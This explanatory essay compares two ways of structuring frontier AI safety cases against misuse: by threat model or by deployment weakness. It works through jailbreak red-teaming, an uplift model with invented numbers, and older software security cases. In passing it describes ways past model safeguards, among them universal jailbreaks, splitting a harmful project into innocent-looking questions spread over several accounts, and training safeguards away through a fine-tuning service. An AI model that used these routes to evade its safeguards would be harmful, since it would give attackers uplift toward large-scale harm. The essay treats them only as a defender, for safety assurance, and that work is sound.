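# Organising frontier AI safety cases: threat models or deployment weaknesses

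## What a safety case is and what it can be organised around

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power, petrochemicals and transport. Since about 2024, AI developers and government institutes have tried to adapt it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The author of a case about misuse has to decide early how to divide the argument. One option is to list attackers, with their abilities and routes to harm, and argue that each of them fails. The other is to examine the deployment one safeguard or access path at a time and argue that none has a weakness serious enough to matter. An access path is any way of reaching a model or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

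Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the method to a loss of faith in the set design rules that safety assurance in those industries used to rely on. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until given a convincing argument that it is safe. Test results or a checklist of good practice are not enough on their own, because the author still has to explain why they are sufficient evidence of safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the safety case as running from the start of development until the system is decommissioned, and counts carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building among the fields that have adopted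 it.

Safety cases are widely used, but Buhl, Sett and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work, and that some critics think they create a false sense of assurance. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, which is some evidence in their favour, but practitioners may be biased because they write the safety cases.

### The parts, and how the top claim splits

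A safety case has a claim at the top, which is a statement that is either true or false, and evidence (test results, audit reports, monitoring logs) at the bottom. Arguments explain why the lower items support the higher ones. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example for a coding agent at a company it calls RobotCorp. The example's top claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months, updates included, is less than 1 in 10,000. The example also records defeaters, which are reasons that could undo a claim. It concludes that someone could make the case for deployment once the company has put the specified controls in place and the evidence has come in, not that the agent is safe to deploy today.

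A safety case also has a context, which sets the conditions under which the argument holds, and assumptions, which the argument relies on but the case doesn't prove. Buhl and colleagues sketch both for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters. In their context, anyone with a free online account can access the model, and an AI monitor flags suspected violations to a member of staff. One assumption concerns time. The sketch includes a margin for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, and the developer has to write a new case once the model exceeds that margin. The objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year.

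The two dominant notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). A GSN case is drawn as a tree in which claims are called "goals", the rule for splitting a goal is a "strategy" and evidence is a "solution", with separate boxes for context and assumptions. CAE uses the three kinds of node in its name, and the reasoning goes in an argument node between a claim and whatever supports it.

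Nobody can test "this system is safe enough" directly, so the author breaks the claim into smaller ones until evidence can settle each of them. This is called decomposition, and each step follows a rule. *Security Assurance Cases* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato, 2021), a systematic review of research on security arguments for software, gives a small example. The top claim is that a product is secure. The rule is to argue each security requirement separately, which produces one claim that the product encrypts private data and another that it meets its access control requirements. Test results support each claim. The rule comes with an explicit assumption that the developers have identified all the security requirements.

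The whole argument leans on that assumption. Both sub-claims could be true and well tested while the product remains insecure, because of a requirement nobody wrote down. A little arithmetic shows the same thing for a claim stated as a probability. If an author divides the possible causes of harm into *n* branches, then

P(harm) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + r

where each p is the probability of harm through one listed branch and r is the probability of harm through anything off the list. Suppose RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 10,000 had five branches under it, and testers showed each to be below 1 in 100,000. The branches together would use up at most half of the limit. The case would still need r to be below 1 in 20,000, and no test of the five branches bears on r at all. The statement that r is small enough to ignore is the completeness claim.

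A different rule for dividing the case gives different branches, and so a different search for evidence and a different r. Buhl and colleagues divide their sketch by dangerous capability and claim that the model falls short of each of several red lines. They therefore rely on capability tests and on expert consultation about where the lines belong, and their completeness claim is that no capability without a red line could lead to catastrophe. The rule also affects the developer's ordinary work. Mohamad and colleagues point out that a case based on threat analysis requires someone to have analysed threats across the product and at several stages of development. A company that did not do this must either reorganise how it works or choose another structure.

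### Threats, weaknesses and attacks

People often use "threat" and "vulnerability" interchangeably, but a safety case that confuses them will have muddled branches. *Being Vulnerable to the Threat of Confusing Threats with Vulnerabilities* (Johnston, 2010) aims to separate the two. Johnston worked on physical security in Argonne National Laboratory's Vulnerability Assessment Team. His paper is a short viewpoint article that was not peer reviewed, but its definitions are clear and apply well to AI.

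Johnston defines a threat as who might attack which assets, when and where, with what resources and goal, and with what probability. This can include the general kind of attack, such as a car bombing, but not details of the security measures the attacker must defeat. A vulnerability, or weakness, is "a specific weakness in security (or a lack of security measures)" that several kinds of adversary could typically exploit. An attack is an attempt to harm valuable assets, usually by exploiting one or more weaknesses. In one of his examples, the threat is that thieves could break into a facility and steal equipment, and the weakness is that the lock on the building's doors is easy to pick.

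The two do not match up one to one. The bad lock serves a thief, a spy and a vandal equally well, and a thief who finds the lock replaced can look for a window. Johnston draws a further distinction that matters for AI deployments, between a weakness and a mere feature. A public road running close to a facility is a feature. It turns into a weakness only in combination with a way of attacking, such as a truck bomb, and without such a scenario the only apparent remedy is to get rid of the road. A public chat interface is a feature in just this sense. (Johnston goes on to argue that understanding weaknesses is worth more than understanding threats, a view that depends partly on which of the two lists anyone can hope to complete.)

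### One deployment, divided twice

Suppose a developer has an assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if its safeguards were removed. People can reach it in three ways. Anyone can open a free account on a public interface. Businesses hold enterprise accounts and build the assistant into their own products. The developer's staff use an internal tool with lighter filtering, because they need to see how the model behaves. As safeguards, the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests (refusal training) and uses separate models to screen requests and answers (classifiers). It also checks the identity of enterprise customers, bans accounts, and logs what staff do with the internal tool.

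The top claim is the same however the author divides it: for six months after release, the assistant as deployed adds less than a stated limit to the harm that attackers could be expected to cause without it. That added harm is the model's uplift. In a threat-organised case, the next level might read:

- A novice working alone from a free account gives up, or loses the account, before getting enough help to cause large-scale harm.
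- A small group with money but no specialist training, which buys or develops a way past the refusals, still does not get enough help.
- A person who steals or abuses an enterprise account does not get enough help before the developer or the customer notices.
- An employee who turns the internal tool to this purpose does not get enough help before a colleague sees the logs.

In a weakness-organised case, the level beneath the same top claim might read:

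- On the public interface, refusal training and classifiers stop nearly all harmful requests in the domain, and bans remove the accounts that keep trying.
- On enterprise accounts, the same classifiers screen every request, no customer setting switches them off, and identity checks tie each account to a known business.
- On the internal tool, only named staff can log in, and a reviewer sees suspicious sessions soon enough to act.

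The two trees need different evidence. To support the claim about the lone novice, the developer needs to know what novices can do, how long they persist, and how far partial help would take them. Trials with real people and the judgement of specialists are the natural evidence for this. To support the claim about enterprise accounts, the developer needs configuration audits, tests of the classifiers on enterprise traffic, and a red team (people or systems engaged to find ways past the safeguards).

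The completeness claims differ just as much. The threat-organised case depends on no other kind of attacker or route to harm adding enough to break the limit. That claim is about people outside the company, many of whom have not yet formed any plan. The weakness-organised case depends on these three paths being the only ways to reach the model or its weights, and on the developer having looked for every kind of flaw in them that matters. This mostly concerns the developer's own systems, which an engineer can inventory, though inventories also miss things, such as a trial service for one customer that nobody shut down.

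Each tree can miss risks that the other is more likely to catch. A tree organised by threat model might miss a former contractor whose login to the internal tool still works, because he may not appear on anyone's list of attackers. A routine check of who can log in would find him. A tree organised by deployment weakness might miss a group that patiently breaks a harmful project into innocent-looking questions and spreads them over public and enterprise accounts. Every safeguard might perform as its branch requires on the requests it handles, and the group might still get what it wants. An author who had to follow that group from first question to finished weapon would be more likely to notice the problem.

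Changes in circumstances illustrate Johnston's point about the lock. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that makes the assistant answer almost any harmful request in the domain, every attacker who hears of it can use it, so the developer has to reopen most of the threat-organised tree. In the weakness-organised tree, the developer has to reopen only the paths whose filters the method defeats. If the developer instead learns that a well-funded group has taken an interest, it adds one branch to the threat-organised tree, but every access-path claim in the weakness-organised tree that assumed weaker attackers is now in doubt.

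### What authors of earlier security cases chose

Writers of software security cases faced this choice long before frontier AI. Mohamad and colleagues searched three research libraries in January 2019 and narrowed 8,440 results to 51 papers on security assurance cases, which are safety cases whose claims concern security. They found 26 approaches to building a case in those papers and recorded the rules each one uses to split its claims. An approach can use several rules, often at different levels of the tree of claims.

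| What the claims are divided by | Papers |
|---|---|
| Output of a threat, vulnerability, asset or risk analysis | 8 |
| Requirements | 5 |
| Security properties (such as confidentiality, integrity, availability) | 5 |
| System or security goals | 4 |
| Software components or features | 3 |
| Security standards and principles | 2 |
| A ready-made model of argument | 1 |
| Phases of the development life cycle | 1 |

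The most common category, with eight papers, groups together the options compared here, but the reviewers also list each paper's approach. Two papers divide by vulnerabilities alone and two by both threats and vulnerabilities. Two more combine threats with something else (assets in one, availability and goals in the other). One divides by risks, and one by prevention and detection. So neither option was dominant. The three papers that divide by component arguably belong on the weakness side, since a component is a place to look for flaws. GSN was the most common notation, used in 27 of the 51 papers, compared with nine for CAE.

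These numbers describe proposals and are weak evidence about what works. Mohamad and colleagues found no correlation between the kind of approach and the rule it used, and they complain that nobody had compared the approaches across industries and contexts. Of the 36 papers that tried to validate their proposals, 21 used an illustrative example and only three used an experiment. Fewer than a quarter of the 51 papers had an author from industry. The reviewers also warn that if teams inside one company divide their cases by different rules, it becomes hard to combine those cases into one for the whole product.

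### Who uses AI safety cases, and for what

Most writers on safety cases have in mind the decision whether to go ahead with a release. Buhl and colleagues describe a sequence in which the developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. In 2024 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) identified two companies whose plans included something similar. Anthropic's outline of policies for more dangerous models included "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind listed a "safety case with red team validation" among its deployment measures.

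Safety cases can also inform smaller decisions. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for AISI, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues imagine an engineering team deciding whether to train a model to refuse questions about stealing from a bank. They also imagine an incident team that sees a new jailbreak on social media and consults the existing safety case to judge whether the safeguards still suffice. They thought safety cases were, for now, most useful inside companies. They also said that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system, and that even how to word the top claim is an open problem.

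By late 2026 OpenAI had begun to put safety cases into practice. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called them "an aspirational north star", while proposing that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A model at OpenAI now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outside customers. Two days before that post, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire). Their first work is "complementing our safety cases", according to a company statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Any research task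 in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety justification, according to The Insider's Russian-language news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for handling severe risks, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these reports are to contain threat models, evidence, mitigations, risk analyses and reviews of past decisions. They include most of the ingredients of a safety case, but they are published on a regular schedule and cover the company's overall risk, whereas a safety case in the older sense addresses one decision about one system.

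## Building the case around a specified attacker and route to harm

A developer can argue that a particular attacker will fail either because the model is too weak to help much, or because safeguards prevent the attacker from getting the help it could give. Researchers have written a sample case of each kind, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* lists both in its survey of safety case research. It notes that none of the work it cites on the subject had been formally peer reviewed, probably because the field moves so quickly.

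### Arguing that the model cannot help

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out an inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. An inability argument holds that the system cannot do the harmful thing even with no safeguards in place. They chose it because it is the simplest and best understood safety argument, and because developers were already relying on it, sometimes without stating it.

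They set out to show that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed. They deliberately don't put a number on "unacceptable", because they think a number would suggest a rigour that nobody can yet achieve when turning test scores into risk.

Goemans and colleagues first divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use techniques already seen in the world, and novel ones, which do not resemble anything known. The list is complete because "novel" just means "not conventional", but everything unforeseen then falls into a branch where no one knows what to test. For novel attacks, they fall back on monitoring after release, a protocol for revising the case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. They also record two defeaters. Harm could occur faster than the developer can notice and respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

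Each claim in the conventional branch concerns a risk model, which combines an actor (the attacker), a harm vector (a method, such as spear phishing or writing malware) and a target. For example, one claim is that the system cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues rank the actors in seven tiers.

| Tier | Profile | Resources for one operation |
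|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | No coding or security skill, such as a disgruntled worker | Up to $1,000, several weeks |
| Technical non-expert | Some technical skill, such as a data analyst | Up to $1,000, several weeks |
| Cybersecurity apprentice | 1–3 years of professional experience | Up to $1,000, several weeks |
| Cybersecurity practitioner | 3–10 years of professional experience | Up to $1,000 |
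| Cybersecurity expert | No profile given | No figure given |
| Moderately resourced state | Many specialists, or a commercial intrusion company | $1–10 million, several months |
| Well-resourced state | Expertise in every part of the field | $10 million–$1 billion, years |

In this template, a model gives uplift if it raises an actor's performance to that of a higher tier. This is a coarser measure than extra expected harm. For example, a model that let an apprentice run a hundred ordinary attacks in the time one used to take would not count as giving uplift. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say a better framework should cover larger and more frequent attacks.

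The developer can test only the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities, instead of every combination of actor, method and target. It reasons that an AI model that cannot help with these is unlikely to be a worry elsewhere. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that the same tasks are hard for AI models and for people. That isn't always true, so the developer also needs evidence that it has ordered the risk models correctly.

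The developer can't test a risk model directly by having an amateur attack a real power station, so it uses proxy tasks. These are two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to find a string hidden in a target system. One covers discovering vulnerabilities and the other covers exploiting them. Evaluators first measure how well each tier of actor does using only internet search. They then test the model on its own, with a person giving hints, and as a chat assistant to human participants. If the model never brings a non-expert up to the apprentice's score, the claim about that risk model holds.

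A low score means little if the tasks don't represent a real attack well. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that automated evaluations are broad and reproducible but model the back and forth of real misuse poorly. Trials with human participants model this better. Goemans and colleagues want better trials, but note that volunteers may not share a real attacker's motives and constraints. They also list as a defeater that evaluators may have commercial reasons to choose tasks the model does badly on.

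A low score may also mean that the evaluators didn't try hard enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of how it plans to prevent severe harm, cites work by Glazunov and Brand that improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, using techniques such as giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. An attacker who discovered such techniques after release would have a much stronger model than the one assessed in the safety case. Goemans and colleagues therefore want evaluators to put in at least as much effort as the actor in the risk model could, which for the most capable actors means using the best known methods, including fine-tuning. They also suggest setting thresholds low enough to leave a margin.

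### When inability stops being an option

Shah and colleagues define capability thresholds as levels at which access to a model would make an attacker significantly more able to cause severe harm than existing tools do. Once a model reaches one, they write, inability arguments are no longer enough to justify deployment. In practice, these arguments fail somewhat earlier, as soon as the developer can't show that its model is below the threshold, because the burden of proof is on the developer.

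This was starting to happen by early 2025. OpenAI wrote that several evaluations put its models "on the cusp" of its high-risk threshold, and in May Anthropic activated the stronger protections it calls ASL-3 for its latest model. When a developer reports that a leading model has crossed a threshold in some domain, the safety case for that domain has to rest on something other than inability. Developers can still argue inability for weaker models, and for leading models in domains where they remain below the threshold.

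Different companies' reports about thresholds are hard to compare. Two companies that both report a model as "below the threshold" may mean quite different things. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, notes that developers differ substantially in how they define and test thresholds. It also cites a finding from an earlier framework, STREAM, that no single model report met STREAM's criteria for reporting chemical and biological evaluations.

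For models past a threshold, Shah and colleagues propose a safety case built on mitigations. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests or suppresses the capability, monitors use, restricts access to vetted users and protects the weights from theft. It may also help society prepare, for instance by using AI to patch vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. A red team then picks an assumption that the written safety case relies on, such as that the classifiers detect anyone asking about one particular step in making a biological weapon, and searches for inputs that break it. If the team finds any, the developer has to decide whether the case still holds. Because a real attacker may try much harder than a tester, Shah and colleagues give the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser filter settings.

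The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a similar process in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to prevent, ideally naming the threat actors and any assumptions.
2. List and describe the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient, from red teams, existing datasets or automated attacks.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks will appear.
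5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the requirement.

The developer specifies the attacker in step 1, so every later step depends on that choice. The principles cover safeguards on the system's behaviour, safeguards on who gets access, and maintenance that keeps both effective, but not protection against theft of the model.

Neither document settles how hard a dangerous capability must be to reach. Shah and colleagues say that red teaming can measure this difficulty, but that relating it to overall risk needs more research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun that work.

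### One attacker and one route

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) attempt that conversion for a hypothetical developer. Tests have shown that the developer's AI assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, which rules out an inability case. The developer instead tries to show that the safeguards reduce the risk to that of a less capable model without safeguards.

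The attacker is a novice, someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. A misuse attempt is a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by a particular route. Clymer and colleagues call the route "pathway Y" and leave it abstract, though they mention novices developing pathogens in several of their supporting points.

The safeguards are refusal training, identity checks, classifiers on requests and answers, account bans (with reports to the police in serious cases), and a bounty for jailbreaks. Every 24 hours, the developer retrains the assistant and classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks.

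Under the bounty scheme, the attacker's budget determines which jailbreaks the developer buys, since it buys any sold on black markets for less than a novice might pay. This novice could afford a jailbreak priced at $20,000, so the developer would have to buy it. Goemans and colleagues assume a novice with at most $1,000, and a developer who adopted that figure could leave the same jailbreak on the market. A safety case built around a novice therefore needs to state the novice's budget.

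Experts on the threat then write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need, covering each stage of the route in the proportions a real attacker would. The team building the safeguards doesn't see the requests, so it can't tune the safeguards to the test. If some requests are too dangerous to show even to the red team, the developer can replace them with milder ones, but has to justify doing so, for example by showing that it trains the safeguards equally thoroughly to refuse both kinds.

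### Timing the red team

The red team tries to get these requests answered. It consists of contractors hired for their skill at evading safeguards and members of the public in a bug bounty programme. The contractors receive a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the risk estimate, while the members of the public are paid only for requests they get answered. Nobody on the team may hold shares in the company, because a shareholder would have a reason to test the safeguards less rigorously.

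Red-teamers can reword a request, split it into parts, and choose which requests to try first. They can also use the internet, other AI models and black markets. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant). Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards. The curve for someone who finds a universal jailbreak would stay flat for a long time, then climb steeply.

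Daily patching makes that climb hard to interpret. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set in an afternoon, before any patch arrived. A real novice would have other work to do between questions, so a patch might block the jailbreak after only a few answers. The developer therefore patches during the test after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Clymer and colleagues suppose that experts have judged that a novice could use at most three answers a day.

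Bans need a separate test, because repeatedly locking red-teamers out of their accounts would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. In the main test, accounts stay open, but the system tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A different red team estimates the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks and open new accounts, and experts adjust the estimate for methods that would be illegal to try. Suppose a red-teamer spends 10 hours on a request and would have lost two accounts, and replacing an account takes 20 hours in the ban test. The request would then count as 50 hours on the curve.

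Finally, the developer combines the individual curves and extrapolates them. Extrapolation is one of the less certain steps, because attackers may carry on for months after a red team has stopped. Clymer and colleagues think developers should generally keep the evaluation running throughout deployment instead of relying on extrapolation.

### From delay to expected harm

Delaying an attacker prevents harm only if the attacker gives up before the delay ends. Clymer and colleagues relate delay to harm with an "uplift model", which compares situations where attackers have no AI assistant (Aₙₒₙₑ), the assistant without safeguards (Aₚᵣₑ), or the assistant with safeguards (Aₚₒₛₜ). In the equations, R is the risk in a given situation, measured as expected harm per year, and U is the uplift.

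(1) U(Aₚₒₛₜ) = R(Aₚₒₛₜ) − R(Aₙₒₙₑ)

(2) R(Aₙₒₙₑ) = a · D · ∫ pₙₒₙₑ(t) f(t) dt

(3) R(Aₚₒₛₜ) = a · D · ∫ pₚₒₛₜ(t) f(t) dt

(4) pₚₒₛₜ(r/Q + E(r)) = pₚᵣₑ(r/Q)

The integrals run over all values of t from zero upwards. The other symbols mean the following:

- a is the expected number of misuse attempts in a year.
- D is the expected damage from each successful attempt.
- t is the time an actor spends on an attempt, and f(t) is the probability density of that time. It describes how persistent attackers are.
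- pₙₒₙₑ(t), pₚᵣₑ(t) and pₚₒₛₜ(t) are the probabilities that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, with no assistant, an unguarded assistant and a guarded assistant.
- r is the number of harmful requests the actor has had answered.
- Q is the number of such requests an actor makes per unit of time with the unguarded assistant.
- E(r) is the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. It varies from one actor to another, and its distribution comes from the red team's curves.

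Equation 4 uses the red team's results. Without safeguards, an actor gets r answers from the assistant in time r/Q. With safeguards, the same answers take r/Q + E(r), but the actor is just as likely to succeed once they have them. This stretches the success curve along the time axis without lowering its peak. The risk falls because fewer actors persist long enough to get far along the curve.

Equation 2 as given here corrects an apparent misprint. At least one version of the paper has pₚᵣₑ(t), the curve for the unguarded assistant, in place of pₙₒₙₑ(t). Clymer and colleagues define pₙₒₙₑ(t) as the chance of success with no assistant deployed but never use it in an equation, and elsewhere they describe the misprinted term in Equation 2 as the risk that exists without the assistant. If a developer copied the misprint, every deployment would pass. Safeguards can only slow an attacker down in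 this model, so the guarded risk can never exceed the unguarded risk, and the calculated uplift would never be above zero.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up to show how the equations work. Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, each success counts as 1 unit of harm, and the developer has set a threshold of 0.30 for uplift. Half of the actors give up after 30 days, while others carry on for 90 or 180. An actor makes one request a day, and the safeguards add a day to each request.

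With safeguards, an actor who spends 30 days gets only as far as they would in 15 days with the unguarded assistant. Likewise, 90 days with safeguards are equivalent to 45 without them, and 180 days are equivalent to 90. The chance of success with the unguarded assistant is 0.005 after 15 days, 0.02 after 30, 0.04 after 45, 0.10 after 90 and 0.20 after 180.

| Time spent | Share of actors | Success without AI | Success, unguarded | Success, guarded |
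|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 180 days | 20% | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With only three possible durations, each integral becomes a short sum:

- Without AI: 10 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.03) = 0.09
- Unguarded: 10 × (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 0.80
- Guarded: 10 × (0.5 × 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.10) = 0.345

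The safeguards reduce the uplift from 0.71 to 0.255, which is below the threshold. The misprinted equation would have given 0.345 − 0.80 = −0.455, incorrectly implying that releasing the assistant made the world safer.

The deployment passes only narrowly. More than half of the remaining risk comes from the 20% of actors who persist for 180 days. If 30% of actors were that persistent and only 40% gave up after a month, the uplift would be 0.32 and the deployment would fail. No red team can measure attackers' patience, so Clymer and colleagues rely on a survey of threat experts.

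Averages can mislead here too. Suppose the safeguards left half of the actors no better off than without AI and did nothing to slow the other half. The risk would be the average of 0.09 and 0.80, which is 0.445, and the uplift would be 0.355. This fails the threshold even though half of the actors get nothing from the assistant, which is a good reason to keep a separate curve for each red-teamer.

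### Testing the six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is plausible for some of the assumptions, but making the others conservative takes substantial work.

They assume that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, the length of an attempt. This leaves out dabblers, who may be far more numerous. In the invented example, if a hundred dabblers a year each had a one in a thousand chance of success with the guarded assistant, and none without it, they would raise the uplift by 0.1 to 0.355. The developer therefore needs evidence that shorter attempts are hopeless.

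They also assume a fixed number of attempts, spread evenly over the year. If the safeguards are equally good all year, the timing doesn't affect the expected harm. But news of a jailbreak could well concentrate attempts in the weeks when it works, which would raise the expected harm.

The assumption that attempts are independent is less demanding than it looks, because expected harm is a sum over attempts and correlation alone doesn't change it. Expected harm would rise, though, if one attacker made the next one's job easier, for instance by posting a jailbreak online. If everyone had a working jailbreak for the whole year, the uplift would return to 0.71.

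The assumption that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes is harder to defend. A capable assistant might attract people who would never have tried otherwise, or help a successful attacker do more damage. The equations use the same a and D with and without the assistant, so they miss both effects. If release attracted two extra attackers a year, the guarded risk in the example would be 0.414 and the uplift 0.324, which is over the threshold. A developer could account for extra attackers by using a higher a in equation 3 than in equation 2, but someone would have to estimate the difference.

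The fifth assumption is that attackers ask a guarded assistant for the same things in the same order as an unguarded one, but take longer. The red team can start with the easiest requests, which makes its results somewhat conservative. But when safeguards are strong, the assumption can lead the model to understate the uplift. If each request took an extra five days, an attacker who spent 180 days would get 30 answers and have a 0.02 chance of success, which is lower than the 0.03 chance with no AI at all. A sensible attacker would stop using the assistant long before that. Using the guarded success rate or the rate without AI, whichever is higher, corrects the error.

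Finally, Clymer and colleagues assume that an attacker makes a fixed number of requests a day and gains little from making more. This assumption suits a person who asks a question and then spends the day in a laboratory, but it fits less well when the attacker can have software send the requests. Goemans and colleagues call for evaluating automated use separately, since an agent built on the model could be more capable than a person chatting with it. Clymer and colleagues answer that the daily number should be an upper bound for the whole route. That is right in principle, but the bound could be very high for an automated attacker, so the three answers a day in their example would not be a safe choice.

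The measured uplift also depends on the baseline. Clymer and colleagues define Aₙₒₙₑ as a world with no AI assistant deployed, but an attacker who can't use this assistant can usually turn to another company's. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) instead defines harmful uplift relative to existing public tools. Suppose that other models raise the chance of success without this assistant to 0, 0.03 and 0.06 for the three groups. The baseline risk would rise from 0.09 to 0.21, and the uplift would fall from 0.255 to 0.135, even though the developer had not improved anything. The lower figure is a fair measure of what one more release adds, but if every developer measures against everyone else's products, each can report a small uplift while the total risk keeps growing. A safety case should state which baseline it uses, and preferably give both results.

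### What the claims rest on

The developer assembles all of this into a tree of claims, with C0 at the top:

- **C0:** The assistant does not increase risk in a class of harms, X, above the threshold.
- **C1:** The only way it could do so is by helping novices along pathway Y.
- **C2:** If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, risk through pathway Y stays below the threshold.
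- **C3:** The safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as the deployment lasts.

Most of the detail is under C2, where the claims are that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month of noticing the problem, that the evaluations put a conservative bound on risk a month ahead, and that this bound is currently below the threshold. The month is arbitrary, and Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure of the safeguards to show that it is short enough. The claims further down are that the requests are representative, that the safeguards under test are no stronger than the deployed ones, that the red-teamers are more capable than novices, and that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use.

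The wording of C0 needs care because Clymer and colleagues say in one place that the assistant does not "pose" risk above the threshold, and in another that it does not "increase" risk above it. In the invented example, the total risk with safeguards is 0.345 and the uplift is 0.255. With a threshold of 0.30, the deployment fails if C0 refers to total risk and passes if it refers to uplift. Equation 1 implies that C0 refers to uplift, but a regulator reading only the top claim might not realise this.

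The quality of the evidence varies a lot across the tree. The developer can support the claims about the red team with hiring records, payment rules and test results. For the representativeness of the requests, the six assumptions and the numbers from threat experts, the only evidence offered is "expert assessment". C1 also rests on experts' reading of capability tests, and the case relies on it to exclude every attacker who is not a novice and every route except Y. The calculation therefore leaves out a skilled group with $300,000. To cover that group, the developer would need either a second uplift model or a good reason to think that the assistant adds little to what the group can already do.

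C3 depends more on the deployment than on the attacker. Clymer and colleagues support it with the developer's procedures and a judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. But Shah and colleagues note that an attacker could get around safeguards on the ordinary interface by using a fine-tuning service to train them away, or by stealing the weights and running the model without them. The red team in the Clymer case tests only the assistant's own interface, so its curves don't cover attackers who find an untested path.

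### Harms this kind of case handles badly

Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to its details. A developer could address the uncertainty by making every estimate conservative, but they worry that overdoing this would keep raising false alarms and burden the developer needlessly. The AI Security Institute, which summarises the work in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, expects other developers to need different thresholds, threat models and safeguards.

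This method is hard to apply to a harm with many routes because the request set has to represent all of them. For malicious software, a manageable set that does this may not exist. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing test tasks that are unusually easy, or unusually close to legitimate work, so that if the red team can't get help with those, an attacker probably can't get help with the rest. The developer would still need evidence or expert judgement to show that the chosen tasks are the easiest to get past the safeguards.

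The method also works poorly for harms that take only a few requests. In the invented example, a one-day delay for each answer uses up half of a 90-day attempt because the attacker needs a new answer for every day of work. Someone who needed only three answers would lose three days, and the safeguards would barely reduce the risk. Fast attacks are also a problem, because an attacker who can do large-scale harm within days of finding a jailbreak will finish before a developer with a month to respond has fixed it. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open question.

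## Building the case around weaknesses in the deployment

The red team in the Clymer case tests one interface, so the developer needs another reason to believe that attackers won't get in elsewhere. An author who organises the case by weaknesses starts with that problem and considers who might attack afterwards.

### Dividing the claim by stage of development

Software engineers were writing cases like this long before frontier AI. Goodenough, Lipson and Weinstock (2007), in *Arguing Security*, give a partly finished example from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The top claim is that a system is acceptably secure, and a note beside it defines "acceptably", for instance by citing a privacy law. They divide the claim by the stages at which weaknesses arise (requirements, design, coding and operation). Testing has no branch of its own because test results serve as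 evidence throughout the case.

They follow the coding branch down to the evidence for one kind of flaw, the buffer overflow. This is a mistake that lets a program write more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and an attacker can sometimes use it to run their own code. At the time, attackers had exploited it more than any other class of weakness. In words, the branch reads:

- The system is acceptably secure.
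  - The code has no defects that make it insecure.
    - The code has no buffer overflows.
      - The programmers know how to avoid them. (Evidence: training credentials.)
      - Experienced programmers reviewed the code and found none. (Evidence: review results.)
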